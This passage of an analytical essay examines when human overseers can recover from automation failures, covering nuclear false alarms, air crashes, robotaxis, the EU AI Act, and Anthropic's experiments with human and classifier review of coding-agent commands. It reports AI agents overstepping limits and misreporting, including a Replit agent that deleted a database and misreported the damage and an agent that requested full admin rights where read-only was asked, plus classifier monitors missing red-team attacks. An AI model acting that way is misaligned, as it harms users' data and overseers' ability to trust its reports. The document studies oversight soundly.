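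Other false alarms support his view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the site's computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling his superiors. The computer's simulation of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff as a real alarm. Nobody began the procedure for retaliation, and a command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

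In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one put its unit on alert, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. This case is more useful than Petrov's for estimating how often people overrule a faulty machine, because it includes a centre that obeyed the false order. But it is a single event, the centres may have consulted one another, and the order was to raise readiness, not to fire.

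Petrov made the right decision, but the Soviet Union's safety did not depend on him alone. If he had dismissed a real attack, his country could still have retaliated. The waiting policy also made it easier for him to doubt the computer.

### What Petrov had that many overseers lack

Petrov had a second source of evidence, a picture from the same satellites that had raised the alarm. It could not have exposed every fault in the satellites, but it bypassed the software that had failed. Ground radar, a separate system, showed nothing unusual when the missiles should have come into view. PBS compares four false alarms in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia. In three of them, officers decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a massive attack.

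He also knew the system's weaknesses from working on it. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department responsible for its algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. He therefore had good reason to know that the military had put it into service before it was fully ready. The crews of the Lion Air 737 MAX, by contrast, did not know that MCAS existed.

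Petrov also had the authority to contradict the computer's alarm. His superiors expected the duty officer's own assessment alongside it. Sweeney reports that Petrov believed his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, this safeguard depended on who was on duty that night.

### Can people catch a dangerous command?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The NASA crew showed this bias when it believed a false overspeed warning and descended. People who approve coding agents' commands are particularly at risk, because almost every command they see is harmless.

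Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

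Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a classifier model reviews commands by sorting them into safe and risky. The company published the two totals and the number of commands that only one reviewer blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
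| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Using both reviewers would have helped very little. Together they blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, and they may have caught fewer because those commands were harder for anyone to recognise.

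The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose live database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product that did better. It also did not report how often either reviewer blocked safe commands in the experiment, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these weaknesses probably do not account for the poor human result, because developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still miss more than half.

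Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved commands by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

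### What users do as they gain experience

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests are safe. Permission requests can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day, while a plan deals with what the user wants to achieve. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people read more closely when the question is worth their attention, though it does not measure how many errors they catch, because some users reject a plan after changing their minds.

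Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue." Many people escape it by turning the requests off. About 62% of users have at some point used a mode that skips the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before it runs shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Interruptions also rose over the same range, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps.

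Experienced users therefore act less like approvers and more like overseers, which Anthropic interprets as a deliberate change of strategy. The change may be sensible, but oversight fails when the overseer isn't watching, as in the Uber safety driver's case, and the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or soon enough.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts a session as troubled if the record shows clear evidence of failure, such as an error or a failed test.

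| Troubled sessions | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests | 4% | 15% |
| Succeeded at least partly | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Failed, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

The last two ranges also include users of intermediate skill, who did almost as well as experts, so a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, but an AI model judged each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the advantage of expertise.

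### What European law requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act turns some of Petrov's advantages into legal requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

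- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

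*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that other articles of the Act cover risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight is meant in particular for the risks that remain after those measures. The overseer is therefore left with the problems the engineers could not solve, much as Bainbridge described.

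None of these duties applies yet. Every rule in the Act was due to be in force by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The requirements apply indirectly to aviation, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aircraft.

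Critics doubt that the EU AI Act's requirements will make human oversight effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause automation bias. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

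Anthropic's experiment gives these doubts some support. Its testers could see and refuse each dangerous command, yet they stopped only about one in seven. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider could supply the information, the warning about bias and the stop button, and the overseer could still miss most failures.

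*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* favours a proposal by the researcher Green to move responsibility from individuals to institutions. An institution would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the public or its representatives would then review the decision. This would put the scrutiny at a stage when people have time for it, but it would not help with a failure already in progress. Someone or something would still have to watch the system while it runs.

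### Keep people in control, or automate the oversight?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good.

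It may be harder to tell when AI is going wrong than to step in. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

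The case for automating oversight starts from the same difficulty, that agents issue more commands than a person can read carefully. A classifier can check each one without getting tired. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 for this reason. The company gives an example from its own offices, where someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it.

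However, the classifier is also an AI model and makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the classifier probably misses fewer dangerous commands in ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

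Auto mode also falls back on a human. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the cases the automation couldn't settle, perhaps after hours without reviewing any actions.

Automated checks are compatible with Burnham's principle if people still choose the goals and set the limits, and can halt the system. The evidence from Claude Code supports handing routine approvals to software so that people can focus on plans and high-stakes changes. Someone still has to supervise the classifier to notice when it stops working.

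### An overseer in name only

A person without time, information or practice can recover a system only when something else gives a clear warning and stopping is safe. For example, anyone can press the red stop button on a factory robot. A stop button is of little use in an aircraft, or after an AI agent has deleted a database.

Without enough time, information and knowledge of the system, a nominal overseer will rarely recover from a failure except by luck. Petrov had several minutes, a second view of the evidence and long experience with the software. The captain of Qantas 72 was alert and highly trained, but he lacked the information he needed to prevent the second dive.

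Anthropic's testers had the information on the screen, but they probably lacked practice at finding anything wrong. Their results after 50 requests suggest that ordinary reviewing does not provide that practice, since someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands mainly practises approving them.

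## Comparing the cases, and what to require before the human is removed

The people in these cases had or lacked more than practice at finding faults. The table compares 14 cases on several other factors.

| Case | Time available | People involved | Independent information | Automation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm (1983) | Several minutes | Duty officer and crew, with more command centres above them | Sensor picture that bypassed the faulty software | Hindered: reported launches that had not happened | Officer judged the alarm false |
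| United 232 (1989) | 44 minutes | Four pilots | Gauges, and a look at the wings from the cabin | Played little part | Crashed at the airport; 184 of 296 survived |
| Qantas 72 (2008) | Two minutes before the first dive | Flight crew, with advice by phone afterwards | Working displays, but nothing that pointed to the right switch | Hindered: caused both dives | Landed; at least 119 injured |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Under four minutes | Two pilots | Loss of thrust was obvious | Helped: protected against a stall | Landed on a river; all 155 survived |
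| Air France 447 (2009) | Just over four minutes | Two pilots, then three | Pitch and thrust readings still valid | Hindered: disconnected without giving the cause | All 228 died |
| Qantas 32 (2010) | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Five pilots | Fuel leak visible from the cabin and on a tail camera | Mixed: autopilot flew, but alerts came in a flood | Landed; nobody hurt |
| Uber test car (2018) | 5.6 seconds after detection | One operator | The view through the windscreen | Hindered: suppressed braking for a second | Pedestrian died |
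| Lion Air 043 (2018) | About 1.5 hours | Three pilots | Second set of instruments | Hindered: pushed the nose down | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 (2018) | About 11 minutes | Two pilots | Second set of instruments | Hindered: the same | All 189 died |
| Ethiopian 302 (2019) | About 6 minutes | Two pilots | Second set of instruments, and a manual change describing the fault | Hindered: the same | All 157 died |
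| Cruise robotaxi (2023) | Seconds | Nobody in the car | None once the woman was out of the laser's view | Hindered: pulled over after the collision | Woman dragged 20 feet |
| Replit database (2025) | No fixed limit | One user | A rollback function to try | Hindered: deleted the data, then misreported the damage | Data restored |
| JetBlue 1230 (2025) | Four or five seconds | Flight crew | Not established | Helped: autopilot corrected the dive | Landed; 22 minor injuries |
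| Waymo blackout (2025) | Hours | Remote agents and city dispatchers | The cars' own view of each junction | Mixed: crossed most dark signals, but sent too many requests for help | Most stopped cars drove on; one ambulance 40 minutes late |

In every case where people recovered fully, someone had information that did not come through the faulty part and a control that still worked. Petrov could look at the sensor picture and had the authority to contradict the computer. The captain of Lion Air 043 could compare two sets of instruments and had switches that stopped the motor. The captain of Qantas 72 had good instruments but no control that worked during the dives.

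Air France 447 is the clearest exception to this pattern, because its pilots had valid pitch readings and working controls throughout. The crew of Lion Air 610 had the same switches as the crew of the flight before it. Good information and a working control therefore seem necessary for recovery, but they are not enough.

The time available is a weak guide to whether a crew will recover. The crew of US Airways 1549 saved everyone in less than four minutes, while Lion Air 610 flew for nearly three times as long before crashing. Extra pilots helped on United 232 and Qantas 32, but on Air France 447 a third pilot returned to the cockpit too late to help. JetBlue 1230 differs from these cases because the autopilot corrected the dive, and no person could have done it much faster.

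### Counting the harm on both sides

A machine that recovers less often than people can still be the safer choice, because people also cause harm. Suppose that in a million hours of operation with a person in place, N dangerous novel failures occur, the person recovers from a share r of them, and people's own mistakes add harm h. Count each failed recovery as one unit of harm. The expected harm with a person is

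N(1 − r) + h

and without one it is

M(1 − s),

where M and s are the machine's own number of failures and its own recovery rate. M has to include the dangerous situations that the machine gets itself into, such as misreading a pedestrian. Otherwise the comparison counts people's everyday mistakes but not the machine's.

Both examples below are invented. They differ only in h.

| Per million hours | Invented city taxi | Invented aircraft |
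|---|---|---|
| Failures with a person (N) | 10 | 10 |
| Person's recovery rate (r) | 90% | 90% |
| Harm people add (h) | 20 | 0.5 |
| **Harm with a person** | 10 × 0.1 + 20 = **21** | 10 × 0.1 + 0.5 = **1.5** |
| Failures without a person (M) | 12 | 12 |
| Machine's recovery rate (s) | 50% | 50% |
| **Harm without a person** | 12 × 0.5 = **6** | 12 × 0.5 = **6** |

Removing the person cuts the harm by more than two-thirds in the taxi but quadruples it in the aircraft. The taxi would do less harm without a driver (12) than with one (21) even if the machine never recovered from a failure. In the aircraft, the machine would have to recover from 87.5% of its failures to keep the harm from rising when the person is removed.

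City streets probably resemble the first example, because drunk, tired and distracted drivers make h large. Airlines are harder to place. Human error plays a part in most accidents, so h may well be the larger part of the total, but the total is only about one accident in 629,000 flights, which leaves a machine very little room to do worse than people at anything.

The value of r also changes over time. If Bainbridge was right, it falls as automation takes over routine work, so the fair comparison is with people who have spent years monitoring, not the crew of United 232.

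A single recovery rate can mislead when failures differ in severity. Suppose nine of ten failures would each hurt one person and the tenth would hurt 100. A machine that recovers from all but the tenth has a recovery rate of 90%, with 100 casualties. A crew that recovers from the tenth and only five of the others has a rate of 60%, with four casualties. Weighting each kind of failure by the harm it does, then adding up the results, accounts for severity but still gives only an average. A regulator may reasonably give more weight than that to an event that could strand a whole fleet at once.

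### Requiring lower total harm

If the only aim is to hurt fewer people, the human should be removed as soon as M(1 − s) is the smaller number. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes this case for driverless cars. Kalra and Groves modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, cars that were 10% safer than the average driver went on sale in 2020 and became about 90% safer by 2035, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited for nearly perfect cars, which arrived in 2040 and saved 580,000. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the futures.

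The result leans on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. It also assumes that the public puts up with the crashes in the meantime. Kalra conceded that a backlash after one bad crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the work.)

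Kalra also pointed out that in 2017 there was no accepted way to tell whether a given car had reached the chosen level of safety. That gap has narrowed for injuries, since Waymo's crash record is far better than that of human drivers on the streets it covers. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But those miles came after Waymo had removed the driver, so the original decision to do so had to rest on other evidence.

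### Requiring recovery as good as people's

Pilots and control-room operators are there largely to handle failures nobody foresaw, so one could require the replacement to be at least as good at handling them, with s no lower than r. A developer could not then offset a poor record in emergencies with a large cut in everyday crashes. This matters because passengers in an aircraft that nobody can rescue gain nothing from avoiding accidents elsewhere that would have harmed other people.

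Existing rules do not specifically require an autonomous system to match human recovery from novel failures. Aviation's "equivalent level of safety" requirement applies to the whole operation, and UN Regulation 157 covers only reasonably foreseeable collisions. The European study of single-pilot flying came closer, because it treated a pilot's decisions in unpredictable emergencies as the part of the job that automation could not yet replace.

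If applied everywhere, the requirement would block the invented taxi, even though it cuts total harm from 21 to 6. A defender could limit the requirement to systems in which one failed recovery can kill many people and human operators cause little harm themselves. This seems right to the extent that it protects airline passengers without keeping drunk drivers on the road. The limit still leaves open whose recovery rate sets the standard, and an average crew taken by surprise would set a much lower standard than a famous crew.

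### Requiring a safe fallback whatever the failure

If a machine could always reach a safe state, nobody would need to estimate r or s. Nobody would have to predict the failure either, as long as the fallback did not depend on whatever had failed. Bainbridge came close to this position when she argued that nobody should build a fast, dangerous process without a reliable automatic response.

No machine could meet this standard if it were applied literally. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) says that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", and therefore asks developers to state exactly what they claim. A fallback can also cause harm itself, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath.

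A narrower version of the requirement avoids the objection. The developer names the failures that the fallback must withstand, including the complete loss of the main software, and the conditions under which its end state is safe. A factory robot with a separate power cutoff can meet this requirement, and so can a slow delivery vehicle on a quiet street, though perhaps not on a railway crossing. An airliner's fallback has to fly and land the plane, which makes it nearly as complicated as the system it backs up.

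### Keeping people until their contribution is understood

Holbrook and Null at NASA take the most cautious position. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, they warn that removing people before understanding what they contribute "introduces unknown risks". For example, when a pilot notices an odd vibration and asks for an inspection, the failure this prevents will never appear in a database. M in the formula could therefore be much larger than N, because nobody has counted cases like this.

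The obvious worry is that this requirement could delay removing the human indefinitely, because there is always more to learn about what people do. Meanwhile, people go on causing the harm h. In Kalra and Groves's model, a 20-year delay led to about half a million additional deaths.

The best answer is to replace "understood" with a question researchers can answer. They could record what crews do about malfunctions on a fixed number of ordinary flights, then rerun those malfunctions in a simulator with nobody intervening. The share that ended in an accident would be the figure missing from NASA's 157,000-to-1 calculation. Regulators could set a deadline for this work and decide based on what it had found by then. With a deadline, the requirement is reasonable for airlines, where waiting would lead to few deaths, but it is much harder to defend on the roads.

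### What a run of successes can prove

Three of these requirements depend on numbers that somebody has to measure, and the fallback in the remaining one still needs testing. The calculation for accident-free flights also works for recoveries. If a machine recovers in every one of n trials, testers can be 95% confident that its recovery rate is at least R when Rⁿ is no more than 0.05, which requires

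n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R).

That comes to 29 trials for a recovery rate of 90% and 299 for 99%. If the machine fails once, the numbers rise to 46 and 473.

Good machines will often fail this test. One with a true recovery rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure, so its developer will want to try again. Testers therefore have to count every attempt. A machine whose true rate is just under 90% passes about one time in 20, but with ten fresh sets of trials, it has about a 38% chance of passing at least one.

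Testers can run a few hundred trials in a simulator or on a test server. It is harder to make the trials independent of one another and similar to the failures that will occur later. Twenty-nine variations on a jammed valve are closer to one trial than to 29. Testers also can't randomly sample failures that nobody has imagined, so the result applies only to the kinds of failure they can think of.

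Showing that dangerous failures are rare in the first place, which is the M in the formula, takes far more testing. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to American road deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take the same cars about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Large commercial fleets can now cover 275 million miles, but only after regulators have let them operate.

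The reliability target in aviation is stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed, and ten thousand copies would still need 114 years to produce a single failure. Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem, because the common bugs appear first and the rare ones remain. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

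Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much comfort a perfect record should give. Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. They calculated the chance that it runs for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a long history with similar products. Repairs also weaken the record, since a fix can introduce a new fault. The same should be true of retraining a learned system.

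Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good practice does not guarantee a good result, and that two sets of practices can be compared only by how often accidents follow. They are replying to engineers who concluded from such results that probabilities are no use for design faults and that regulators should insist on good practice instead. They also deny having found one fixed limit for all software. Cheap computers now allow enormous amounts of simulated testing, which leaves doubt about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right.

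### Two systems with the same blind spot

If we can't show that any single system is safe enough, one option is to have other systems check it. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong on the same run only about three times in a trillion.

But software errors are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Two independent programs with that failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. The versions failed together so much more often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

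One cause is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, which matters even if the programmers have nothing in common. Novel failures are hard inputs almost by definition. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each then fails on one in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

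The same problem arises when one AI model oversees another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (February 2025) introduces a measure of how far two language models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for chance. The study found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. It does not cover today's models, but the trend is evidence against the hope that better models will be better overseers of each other.

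An overseer's value depends on how it does with the failures that the machine has already failed to handle. If the overseer, human or not, rescues a share u of those, the remaining harm is

M(1 − s)(1 − u),

plus whatever harm the overseer adds. In the invented aircraft, an overseer would have to rescue three-quarters of the machine's failed recoveries just to match the original crew. Developers usually measure overseers on planted errors, which may be easier to spot. They should also use real mistakes by the machine in question.

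We can't assume that people and models make different mistakes, so a human overseer may not catch what a model misses. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier had missed. A different source of evidence helped Petrov. For a machine, the equivalent could be a separate sensor, or a fixed limit that no model can override, such as a lock on deleting live data.

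### Secret faults, and people who face the same ones

A recovery test can't include every failure, but it can include failures that the developer didn't prepare for. Someone other than the developer has to write these. Accident investigators, maintenance engineers and people who operate similar systems would be good candidates. Some faults should come from random damage instead, because outsiders have read the same accident reports as the developers. The testers should also define what counts as a safe state before the first run, so that a robotaxi that stops across the entrance to a fire station does not pass.

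The faults have to stay secret until the test is over, because any fault the developer has seen can end up in the training data. Testers should run the system on their own equipment where they can, since running it on the developer's servers leaves a record of every scenario there. After the test, they can publish the faults so that others can check the scoring, then write new faults for the next version.

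The human teams should be ordinary crews who face the same faults as the machine, with the same information. Neither the crews nor the machine should get any warning of what will fail or when. The pilots in the simulated returns to LaGuardia did have such warning.

This comparison needs more trials than a simple pass mark would. Suppose the true recovery rate is 80% for both people and the machine. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the machine is no more than ten percentage points worse, testers need about 200 trials on each side. Crews begin to expect faults after they have met a few, so each crew can supply only one or two useful trials, and testers would need at least 100 crews. NASA's single-pilot trials used 18. Testing that many crews would be expensive, but it would cost far less than developing an airliner.

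Some runs should contain no fault, to catch machines that stop or call for help too readily. These runs would also show whether training on recoveries has made a machine worse at its normal job, as happened in one robot experiment. A few runs on the real equipment are necessary to check the simulator, as NASA learned from its F-15.

Even a very good result leaves some possible failures untested, because the outsiders can't imagine everything either. It would still be much better evidence than a developer's tests on its own list of faults.

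### Removing people in stages, with a way back

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could knowingly accept a looser safety requirement at the start of a system's life. This would be an open political decision about acceptable risk and would not rely on overstating the technical evidence. Kalra and Paddock similarly call for regulations that can change as the technology does.

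One way to do this is to remove the human's jobs one at a time. The operator becomes an approver, then an onboard overseer, then a remote overseer of several machines. Exposure can also grow in stages, for example from cargo to passengers or from one district to a city. EASA's plan to test its "smart cockpit" with two pilots aboard is a cautious first step of this kind.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how large each stage should be. If the next stage involves as many hours as all the earlier ones together, the chance of completing it without a failure is 1 in 2. If it involves ten times as many, the chance is 1 in 11. These odds assume no other knowledge of the system, so they are pessimistic for a well-tested one. But they show why a clean record with 50 vehicles doesn't justify deploying 5,000, even with identical software.

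Before each stage begins, the regulator should write down the conditions for going back as well as for moving forward. Otherwise a company that has already cut its staff will find reasons to continue. One condition for going back could be any failed recovery from a fault that human teams had handled in the test. Another could be a rise in requests for help, a rule that would have taken Waymo's cars off the road earlier during the blackout.

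Going back to human control is possible only if the people are still there. They need current licences and regular practice at the controls, and the machine has to keep controls they can use. This reduces the saving that motivated the change. A company could show that the arrangement works by running unannounced drills, in which a reserve crew takes over a machine in the middle of a fault and testers measure how long the crew takes to understand what is wrong.

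A robotaxi company can restore human control by parking its fleet and sending out drivers. An airline can ground its aircraft and put second pilots back in them, if it has kept enough pilots. But neither step helps an aircraft already flying without a cockpit, so building aircraft without cockpits should come last and require the strongest evidence.
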